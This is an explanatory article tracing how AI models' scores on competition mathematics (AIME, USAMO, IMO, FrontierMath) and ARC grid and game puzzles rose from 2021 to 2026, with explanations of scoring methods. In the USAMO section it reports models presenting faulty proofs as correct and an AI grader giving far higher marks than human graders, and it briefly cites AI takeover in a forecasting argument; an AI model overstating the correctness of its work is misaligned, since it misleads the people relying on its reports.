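# How AI's Weaknesses in Competition Mathematics and Abstract Puzzles Closed in 2024–2025, and What That Implies for Other Weak Spots

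## The two weak spots and how they were tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text and can write, translate, summarise and program. Until late 2024 they did poorly at competition mathematics, the problems that gifted secondary-school students face in contests, and at the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that most adults can solve without preparation. Both were weak spots, meaning tasks on which AI systems do much worse than their other abilities, or those of ordinary people, would suggest. Within about a year of the first reasoning models, both had largely disappeared. What this history implies for other weaknesses depends a good deal on what the tests measured and how testers counted success.

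### Models, attempts and scores

Every such system starts as a base model, a language model that developers have trained only to predict text. This training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which process billions or trillions of examples, and the network gradually forms representations that let it handle new material (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). A base model can answer questions, but it tends to answer immediately, and its answers often improve if it first writes out some working, called a chain of thought. A reasoning model writes long working by default because its developers have trained it to do so with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

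Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between models with and without reasoning using a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answered a sugar cube and made up a justification for each line. The reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering coffee beans.

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. That leaves testers to decide what to count. The strictest common measure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Testers usually estimate it from several runs: Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, a project that tries models on new mathematics competitions, collect four responses to each question and average the results. Under majority vote, the model makes many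 attempts and submits whichever final answer turns up most often. Pass@k is more generous still. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that solves a question one time in twenty has about a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. The formula applies question by question, though, and an average over a whole test can hide very different cases. A model with a pass@1 of 50 per cent might have an even chance on every question, in which case a handful of attempts will cover nearly all of them. Or it might always solve half the questions and never the rest, and then extra attempts add nothing.

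Pass@k gives credit if any of a model's k attempts is right, whether or not the model could identify which one. Majority vote selects the most common answer, which works when the mistakes are scattered. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 30 per cent of the time. If its errors are spread over dozens of different answers, the right one wins the vote. If 40 per cent of its attempts give the same wrong answer, that answer wins instead, and more attempts make this result more certain.

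### Mathematics: answers and proofs

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, so a program can mark it. The organisers set two papers a year, which gives testers only 30 questions. Balunovic and colleagues assume that each answer is independently correct with probability p, so the variance of a score based on N answers is p(1 − p)/N. For a model that scores 90 per cent with four attempts at each of 30 questions, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points. This probably understates the uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, because the 120 answers come from only 30 questions, so gaps of two or three points between models on the AIME mean little.

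The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) works differently. Contestants get six problems over two days and must write a full proof for each. Graders award up to seven points a problem, 42 in all, with part marks for real progress. Balunovic and colleagues judged in 2025 that software could not yet mark such proofs reliably, so they had experts draw up a marking scheme and two judges grade every anonymised solution independently. (Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are an exception. Software can check them line by line, but the model then has to produce correct code as well as correct mathematics.)

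Some test sets go beyond school contests to research-level problems with checkable answers. The best known is FrontierMath, whose problems require deep knowledge of research mathematics but still have a single answer. Its makers keep the questions private to avoid contamination, which occurs when test questions or close copies appear in a model's training data. Balunovic and colleagues complain that this privacy prevents outsiders from verifying the results and lets the owners give some companies access and not others. They instead run models on public competitions soon after the problems appear.

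A solver can get the right answer to a math problem without being able to prove it. Suppose every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, with no three lines crossing at the same spot, and the problem is to count the regions inside the circle. Two points give 2 regions, three give 4, and four give 8. A solver who assumes the doubling continues, without asking why it happens, will answer 16 for five points. That is correct and would get full marks on a test that checks only answers. A grader who wanted a proof would rightly give almost no marks, because the pattern fails at six points, which give 31 regions.

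Balunovic and colleagues warn that models may likewise reach right answers by pattern recognition or brute-force enumeration. In their 2025 results, the best models beat the top 1 per cent of human entrants on competitions that check only final answers but earned under 40 per cent of the marks on that year's IMO, although specialised systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard the same summer. A high score on an answer-only test such as the AIME still rules out luck, because a blind guess there is right only once in a thousand tries, but it doesn't show what sort of method produced the answers.

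### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then at Google, released ARC in 2019. It is now usually called ARC-AGI-1 because it has had two successors. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and one unstated rule turns every input grid into its output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In the small invented example below, digits stand for colours (0 is black, 1 blue, 2 red, 3 green, 4 yellow, 6 magenta). Language models receive puzzles in roughly the same form.

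```
Example 1             Example 2               Test
2 2 0 0               4 0 0 0                 0 0 1 0 6
2 0 0 0  ->  2 2      0 0 0 4  ->  3 3 3      0 0 0 0 0  ->  ?
0 0 0 1               0 0 0 0                 6 0 1 1 0
0 0 0 0               0 3 3 0                 0 0 0 1 0
```

Example 1 fits several rules. The output might have one cell for each colour or one for each separate shape, and it might be red because the red shape is at the top left or because it is the largest. Example 2 has two colours but three shapes, and its output has three cells, so the cells count shapes. Those cells are green, like the bar at the bottom, which is the largest shape. The output is therefore a strip with one cell per shape, in the colour of the largest. The test grid has four shapes, the largest of them blue, so the answer is a row of four blue cells.

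An answer counts only if it matches the correct grid exactly, including its size, which the solver must choose. Real puzzles use up to ten colours on grids of up to 30 by 30, so an answer can have as many as 900 cells. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, allowed three tries at each test grid, while ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that now runs the benchmark, allows AI systems two. A system may still generate many more candidates before submitting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists runs of 6 and of 1,024 samples per puzzle for o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

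Chollet built the test because he was dissatisfied with how his field measured progress. Researchers compared machines with people at board games and video games, and took high skill as a sign of intelligence. That inference is fair for people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have used a general ability to learn it. But a machine's makers can build in knowledge of the game or supply unlimited practice. They can "buy" skill, as Chollet put it, and skill acquired this way is little evidence of how the system would handle anything else. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it had, and how far the tasks require it to go beyond that experience.

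Chollet designed the puzzles to fit this definition. Solving them requires only knowledge he considered close to innate in people: that objects hold together and persist, that agents pursue goals, and how to do some elementary counting and geometry. It requires no language or facts about the world. Each puzzle has its own rule and about three examples to learn it from. One set of puzzles is kept hidden from both developers and their systems, so practice should not help.

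Whether the design achieved this is debatable. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants to a 2020 competition collectively solved 49 per cent of the private puzzles, relying mostly on brute-force program search. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstraction puzzle and not general intelligence. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's own researchers say they now believe that leading models have trained on a great many ARC-like puzzles, whether by design or by accident. Developers can have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. If that happened, a high score still reflects real skill at inferring the rules of such puzzles, but the skill comes partly from training on similar ones, an advantage Chollet wanted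 to exclude.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grid format, but its puzzles involve several interacting rules or steps that each depend on the one before. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the still grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players must discover both the goal and the rules. It scores players on how few actions they need compared with people.

### Jagged profiles and the meanings of "closed"

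By human standards it is odd to pass professional examinations and fail at grid puzzles. A pattern of strengths and weaknesses so unlike the human one is usually called "jagged". In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner traces the term to a study that Ethan Mollick co-wrote, and credits Andrej Karpathy with popularising it. She reproduces a version of Mollick's diagram, which shows that of the tasks people find about equally hard, some fall well within AI's abilities and others fall outside them. Her own example is a group of 2024 models that correctly answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

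*ARC-AGI-3* calls the term imprecise. It argues that reasoning models do well where the base model already has broad knowledge of a field and exact checks of answers can guide training, and badly elsewhere. Toner's first explanation for jaggedness, that some tasks are much easier to verify than others, is similar. To the extent that these explanations are right, a model's strengths and weaknesses depend on its training, and someone who knew what had gone into the model could guess some of them.

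A weak spot is usually said to have closed when systems match the human baseline, but that baseline depends on which people are tested. For the AIME, Balunovic and colleagues use the top 1 per cent of entrants. In the initial check of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles, two people scored 97 and 98 per cent. At least two people solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, so the panel as a whole scores 100 per cent, but across all attempts, testers solved only 66 per cent of the test grids. A system scoring 80 per cent would beat the typical tester but not the panel. A system's score can also depend on its harness, the software that feeds a model its task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports 62.7 per cent for the model with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

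A test is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one system from another. Saturation depends on the test's difficulty as well as the systems' ability. Chollet and colleagues point out that people at the higher end of the ability range solve over 97 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 without much effort. Its tasks are therefore too easy to measure ability near the top of the human range, and a near-perfect score cannot show that a system reasons as well as such people do.

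The hardest claim to support is that a system succeeds on fresh variants, which are new questions of the same kind or old ones changed enough that a remembered answer is useless. New competitions supply these for mathematics. For ARC, *PotARCin* (2026) returns to the nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1 and tests whether a solver can reuse the rule it has inferred on closely related tasks. With the invented puzzle above, one might ask the solver to draw an input that would produce three yellow cells. This would be easy for anyone who had grasped the rule, but may not be for a system that had only learned to produce plausible outputs. It is best to call a weakness "closed" without qualification only when AI matches the human baseline, and to note whether it does so on one test or on fresh variants as well.

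People who cite the weaknesses of present AI systems as evidence that AI takeover, the scenario in which AI systems seize control from people, must be distant need some reason to expect those weaknesses to last. By ARC Prize's count, language models took four years to climb from 0 to 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and before the end of the fourth year o3 had passed 75 per cent. A forecast based on the earlier rate of progress would have failed within months. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the general point in *AI #197*, an issue of his newsletter on AI, that anyone who assumes AI will only ever do a fixed list of things is starting from a bad premise. Toner, who thinks jaggedness may well persist, also refuses to infer from it that the future will be uneventful.

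## Competition mathematics scores, 2021–2026

In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. Each problem has one final answer, which a program can check. The largest language models of the time solved under 7 per cent of them, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that, if the trend held, making models larger would not be a practical way to reach high scores. In June 2022, Minerva, a Google model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text, solved about 34 per cent with one attempt per problem, or 50 per cent by majority vote over many attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about 42 per cent in March 2023.

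By September 2024 the best models did so well on MATH that their scores no longer distinguished them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced the reasoning model o1, made this point and evaluated models on the AIME.

### The jump on the AIME

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, averaged 12 per cent on the 2024 AIME, fewer than two questions out of 15. With one attempt at each question, o1 averaged 74 per cent. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised this to 83 per cent, and o1 reached 93 per cent when OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts and used a trained scoring function to choose among them. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o came with a single attempt, which scored 62 percentage points higher, while voting added another 9.

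OpenAI's o1-preview, the early version released at the time, scored about 45 per cent with one attempt per question and 57 per cent by vote across multiple attempts. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a score of 97 per cent for o3, and the version of o3 it released the following April scored about 92 per cent with one attempt. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported 80 per cent with one attempt for its R1 model in January 2025 and published the model, so outsiders could run it.

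Contamination probably inflates these scores somewhat, because the 2024 questions had been online for months. But scores also jumped on newer questions. Balunovic and colleagues found that models released before September 2024 scored under 10 per cent on the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, and that scores rose sharply with o1 and its successors. Later that year, GPT-5 scored 88 per cent on the tournament and 95 per cent on the 2025 AIME, averaged over four attempts. The top 1 per cent of human entrants scored about 67 per cent on the tournament and 84 per cent on the AIME.

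### Proofs lag behind answers

Specialised software produced the first strong result on Olympiad proofs. At the 2024 IMO, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions by the IMO's rules. But the systems worked under much easier conditions than contestants do. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) states that experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and that the systems then computed for two to three days. Students get four and a half hours for each set of three problems.

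General-purpose reasoning models were still far behind in the spring of 2025. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 of them on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a six-problem proof contest for which students qualify partly through the AIME. Testing began within hours of the problems' release, and newer models were added later. Each model tried every problem four times. Two of four graders marked each solution, and all four had been on their country's IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for it.

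Seven of the 11 models earned under 5 per cent of the marks. Only one of those seven models' 168 solutions, Grok 3's for Problem 1, got full marks. The best performer, a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, scored 12.6 points out of 42, or 30 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 scored 9.1 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 8.0. These four earned most of their points on Problems 1 and 4, the easiest. The sample was too small to rank the four, but they clearly outscored almost all the others.

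The original DeepSeek-R1 got four in five AIME questions right but averaged only 2 points out of 42 on the USAMO. Part of this gap is because USAMO problems are harder, but the errors that graders recorded also suggest that the models had learned to find answers without learning to justify them. Faulty logic was the most common failure, and models often dismissed a crucial step as trivial. They also checked a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in general. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition in Problem 5, then gave its final answer as the single number 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards models for putting one final answer in a box.

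Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models nearly always presented their solutions as correct, with two attempts by o3 among the few exceptions. They were also bad at catching each other's mistakes. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini mark the solutions, given a correct solution and the marking scheme, it gave QwQ an average of 23.8 points, while the human graders had given 1.2.

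It is unclear what the best score was among models that could not have seen the problems. Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25 per cent, as released before the problems became public. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the same research group, puts the best model released before then at just below 5 per cent, which fits Grok 3's score and implies that Gemini came out afterwards. Either way, models that did very well at finding answers were failing at proofs.

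### Gold at the 2025 Olympiad

Four months after that USAMO, two general-purpose language models reached gold-medal level at the IMO. An advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, scoring 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025). Both wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the contest's time limits, without the internet or outside tools. Of the 630 students who took part, 67 won gold, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and five had perfect scores.

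IMO coordinators marked Google's solutions by the criteria they used for students, though they did not check the system that produced them. OpenAI had not entered the competition, and former IMO medallists graded its proofs, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* adds that there were three, all gold medallists. OpenAI's result therefore lacks the official check that Google's had, though there is no particular reason to doubt the medallists' marks.

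Google had also given its model a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and general hints on how to approach the IMO. DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh later said that a version of Deep Think without IMO problems or contest-specific instructions could get the same score. Deep Think also explores several approaches in parallel and combines them before it answers, so its single submission is not comparable to a single attempt by an ordinary model.

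Publicly available models did much worse on the same problems. GPT-5, released a few weeks after the contest, scored highest in tests by Balunovic and colleagues, with 16 points, 3 short of bronze. To reach that score, it wrote 32 proofs for each problem, compared them in a knockout tournament that it judged itself, and submitted the winner. One grader who looked through some of the unselected proofs estimated that without this selection, scores would have been below 10 per cent.

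*We didn't learn much from the IMO*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that the gold medals were not a sudden leap in ability. Epoch AI had judged in March that available models such as o3-mini already had much of what they needed for many USAMO problems, and that minor improvements might be enough. On that view, a score near zero concealed considerable partial ability. This reading is reasonable, and the fourfold gap between the selected and unselected proofs of public models gives it some support, although that gap is based on one grader's impression.

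### The 2026 contests

A year after *Proof or Bluff?*, the same group repeated the exercise on the 2026 USAMO. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 earned 98 per cent of the marks, averaged over four runs. GPT-5.5 came out in April, a month after the contest, but GPT-5.4, released in the same month as the contest, had already reached 95 per cent. Other leading models scored much lower, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 at 47 per cent.

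This time a jury of three models marked the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. The jury's marks hardly differed from the final ones, so automated marking had also improved greatly since the year before, when o3-mini's marks were too high. It was still not uniformly reliable, as Gemini 3.1 Pro, marking alone, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66 per cent instead of 47.

Scores rose similarly in other competitions. GPT-5.5 scored 97 per cent on both the 2026 AIME and the 2026 Harvard-MIT tournament. On the Putnam, a proof contest for North American undergraduates, a DeepSeek model with a harness that let it check and revise its proofs scored 86 per cent in December 2025, enough for a place among the top three human participants. The official jury marked the entry knowing it came from an AI system. In August 2025, the researchers had also put together a set of 12 problems that four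 leading models failed on all four attempts. By spring 2026, the best score on that set was 80 per cent.

Averaged over all of MathArena's current tests, the best model's score rose from 45 per cent in May 2025 (o4-mini) to 84 per cent a year later (GPT-5.5). These averages are partly estimates, because not every model has taken every test. The researchers fit a statistical model in which the probability that a model m answers question q correctly is

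p = σ(α_q(θ_m − d_q))

Here θ_m is the model's ability, d_q is the question's difficulty, α_q is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. The average of these probabilities over all questions is the model's expected score. This compares old and new models on the same questions, so easier tests can't explain the rise. But the average hides large differences between tests. GPT-5.5 answered 74 per cent of questions taken from recent research papers, but produced valid Lean proofs for only 17 per cent of the research statements on another test.

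In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), announced that their models had achieved perfect scores of 42 at the IMO. Only seven of the 666 contestants did the same. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that it submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading and allowed no human intervention. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, is the lightest in a family of three.

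A third official entry, a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models, scored lower, with 30 points from the official graders (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026). The gold threshold was 29 (British Mathematical Olympiad, *IMO 2026 results*, 2026). The system got full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its built-in checker and a separate jury of models had both put the total at about 32. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* attributes the whole difference to proofs of Problems 3 and 6 that the official graders did not accept.

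Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, said that four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, had also earned a perfect 42 points when he gave them the problems. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the solutions. If AI markers tend to be too lenient on the hardest problems, as they were with Nemotron, a perfect score from them is weaker evidence than one from the IMO's own graders.

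There is better evidence for at least one model outside the official competition. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares five models under a standard that withholds full marks from any incomplete proof. A different model audited each solution, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems both in Anthropic's coding harness and in AutoFyn. None of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in 18 runs. But changing the harness raised the score of one of them, GLM 5.2, from 20.7 points to 32.0, which would move it from bronze to gold by the official boundaries.

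By mid-2026, AI was no longer weak at competition mathematics. This was true of both new and old problems, and of both proofs and final answers, although only some of the leading models performed at the top level.

### FrontierMath

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, every model it tested solved under 2 per cent of the problems. A month later OpenAI reported about 25 per cent for o3. OpenAI had run that test itself, and it had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent on a somewhat different set of problems. Even that was a large improvement on the scores from a few months earlier.

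In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems, on which the best model scored about 5 per cent. Many FrontierMath problems then turned out to be flawed. Epoch AI's corrected edition of June 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems across the whole benchmark and left 43 in Tier 4. On this set OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. It then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

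The first and last Tier 4 scores therefore come from different sets of problems, but errors in the original set can't account for much of the rise. If 42 per cent of the original problems had been flawed, and every flaw had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a model that scored 5 per cent would have had a true score of just under 9 per cent.

### The pace of the gains

The table lists the main results in order. Those from before 2025 are history, and later systems have overtaken all of them.

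| Date | System | Test | Score | Attempts | Tools and other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *History: before 2025* | | | | | |
| 2021 | Largest models of the time | MATH | under 7% | one | none |
| June 2022 | Minerva | MATH | 34%; 50% | one; majority vote | none |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | MATH | 42% | one | none |
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | IMO 2024 | 28/42 | one submission | Lean, human translation, two to three days |
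| Sept 2024 | GPT-4o | AIME 2024 | 12% | average, number not stated | none |
| Sept 2024 | o1-preview | AIME 2024 | 45%; 57% | one; vote of 64 | none |
| Sept 2024 | o1 | AIME 2024 | 74%; 83%; 93% | one; vote of 64; best-scored of 1,000 | none |
| Nov 2024 | Best model tested | FrontierMath | under 2% | one | Python |
| Dec 2024 | o3 | AIME 2024 | 97% | not stated | not stated |
| Dec 2024 | o3 | FrontierMath | 25% | not stated | not stated |
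| *2025 and 2026* | | | | | |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 80% | one | none |
| Spring 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May update) | USAMO 2025 | 30% | average of four | none |
| July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | IMO 2025 | 35/42 | one submission, parallel search | no outside tools; sample solutions and hints |
| July 2025 | OpenAI experimental model | IMO 2025 | 35/42 | one submission | none |
| July 2025 | Best model tested | FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% | not stated | not stated |
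| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | AIME 2025 | 95% | average of four | none |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | IMO 2025 | 16/42 | best of 32, average of four | none |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale | Putnam 2025 | 86% | one submission | proof-checking harness |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | AIME 2026 | 97% | average of four | none |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | USAMO 2026 | 98% | average of four | none |
| July 2026 | dots-note-3.0; Celia (Huawei) | IMO 2026 | 42/42 each | one submission | not stated |
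| July 2026 | Nemotron system | IMO 2026 | 30/42 | one submission, long search | proof-checking harness |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | FrontierMath Tier 4 (corrected) | 97.6% | not stated | not stated |

Progress was slow from 2021 to the middle of 2024. Single-attempt scores on MATH rose by about 35 points in the first two years, and in 2024 a leading model still scored only 12 per cent on the AIME. Then o1 scored 74 per cent. Performance on proofs improved later. Six months after o1 appeared, most reasoning models still earned almost nothing on the USAMO, and it took another year for a model to reach 95 per cent.

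The best AI score at the IMO rose by one problem, or seven points, each year, from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. These even steps understate the progress, because the three results came from very different systems and the first had days of computing time and people to translate the problems. How fast progress appeared also depended on which systems one followed. Someone who followed only publicly sold models would have seen them nearly fail in spring 2025 and score almost perfectly a year later.

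## ARC puzzle scores, 2019–2026

On ARC, as in mathematics, language models' scores rose sharply in late 2024, and ARC Prize has since replaced the original puzzles twice. Both times, models that did well on the old test scored close to zero on the new one, and the new gap closed faster than the one before.

### Programs and language models on ARC-AGI-1

Competition entrants wrote programs solely to solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while AI companies built general language models that could also attempt them. The competition programs run under strict computing limits on a fully private set of puzzles. The leading language models run on their makers' servers, so ARC Prize tests them on a semi-private set, which carries a small risk of leaking. Scores from the two sets are only roughly comparable.

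The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of simple, hand-written grid operations. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, brute-force search remained the dominant approach for three years. In June 2024, ARC Prize announced that the record had reached 39 per cent. That year's competition, with 1,430 teams, raised it to 53.5 per cent. The breakthrough was test-time training, in which a program briefly retrains its neural network on the examples in each puzzle before answering. A large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could score 81 per cent, but no single program came near that.

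Language models started much lower. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, a quarter of what brute-force search had achieved four years earlier. Reasoning training immediately raised scores. OpenAI's o1-preview scored about 18 per cent in September 2024, and the full o1 scored about 32 per cent at its highest setting that December, though both still trailed the best competition programs.

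Later in December, ARC Prize published results for a preview version of o3. With 6 samples per puzzle, the model solved 75.7 per cent of 100 semi-private puzzles at an estimated cost of $26 each. With 1,024 samples, it solved 87.5 per cent at about $4,560 each. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, the preview scored 82.8 per cent with 6 samples and 91.5 per cent with 1,024. The puzzles it failed even with the larger budget included some that people find straightforward. OpenAI had trained this model on three-quarters of a separate set of public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

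The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one tested in December, as the company confirmed to ARC Prize. OpenAI never sold the December model. In ARC Prize's tests that April, the released o3 scored 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53 per cent at medium.

That changed over the following year. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, scored 98.5 per cent in June 2026, slightly higher than either of the two people who first checked the private puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with exactly that score. They may all be failing the same one or two puzzles. If so, the remaining 1.5 per cent probably reflects something peculiar to those puzzles more than any general weakness.

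### ARC-AGI-2: from 3 to 95 per cent

ARC Prize was already preparing ARC-AGI-2 when it announced the o3 preview's results. Early data suggested that o3 might score below 30 per cent on the new puzzles even with a large computing budget, while a smart person would still score over 95. The models available at launch did even worse. In March 2025, ARC Prize reported scores of 0 per cent for language models without reasoning and single digits for public reasoning systems. The released o3 scored about 3 per cent.

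People found the new puzzles harder too. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the average solving time at about 300 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for the original puzzles.

Progress again came from both specialised programs and general models. The 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams, and a team from Nvidia won it with 24 per cent. Its system was a small language model trained on artificially generated puzzles and then further on each test puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the system's cost at $0.20 a puzzle. In December the company Poetiq reached 54 per cent with what ARC Prize (2025) calls a refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises its own attempts. IntuitionLabs identifies this as the first verified score above 50 per cent.

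General models then went well past it. IntuitionLabs gives scores of 69 to 75 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, above the human testers' average of 66 per cent, and 83.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on 9 July, less than 16 months after the test's launch, and GPT-6.2 had the best score in November, at 95.8 per cent. AI systems have overtaken the typical tester by a wide margin, but not the panel as a whole.

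### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. A patient enough program could sometimes stumble on the solution, so the score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level that an AI system completes,

level score = (h / a)²

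where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the level scores 1 per cent. An AI that takes 20 actions gets 25 per cent. Without the square it would get 50, which ARC Prize considered too much credit for such an inefficient solution. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them.

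The baseline comes from ten members of the public who play each game for the first time. ARC Prize ranks the players who finish a level by how many actions they took, and uses the count of the player at or just above the middle, such as the third of five. An AI system that uses fewer actions than this player can earn up to 115 per cent for the level, but the bonus can't make up for levels it fails to complete.

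Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. If an AI completes only the first three levels, taking twice as many actions as the baseline on each, it scores 25 per cent on each of those levels. They carry 6 of the total weight of 15, so its score for the game is 10 per cent. The overall score is the average across games.

To save money, ARC Prize also stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. In practice, the AI in the 100-action example would reach the limit at 50 actions and score nothing.

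Under this scoring, a model that won every game but used 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would get about 7.8 per cent. The commentator Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, misread a score of 7.8 per cent as meaning that a model solved fewer than one in ten of the games. Comparisons with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are also unreliable, because those benchmarks simply count correct answers.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

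No leading model reached 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the test launched in March 2026. Published scores for that month vary because ARC Prize changed the scoring rule soon afterwards. The original rule used the second-best human player as the baseline and gave no bonus for beating that player. Under that rule, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Under the current rule, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 per cent and Gemini had 0.40 per cent.

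The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43 and 0.18 per cent according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored 1.5 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as the human baseline, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

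OpenAI objected that the official setup had lowered its model's score by discarding the model's reasoning after every move. With two settings that preserved this reasoning and condensed older material, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). That is almost five times the official 7.8 per cent, but OpenAI called the improvement a tripling in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its starting score must therefore have been higher than the official one, possibly because it used a different set of games.

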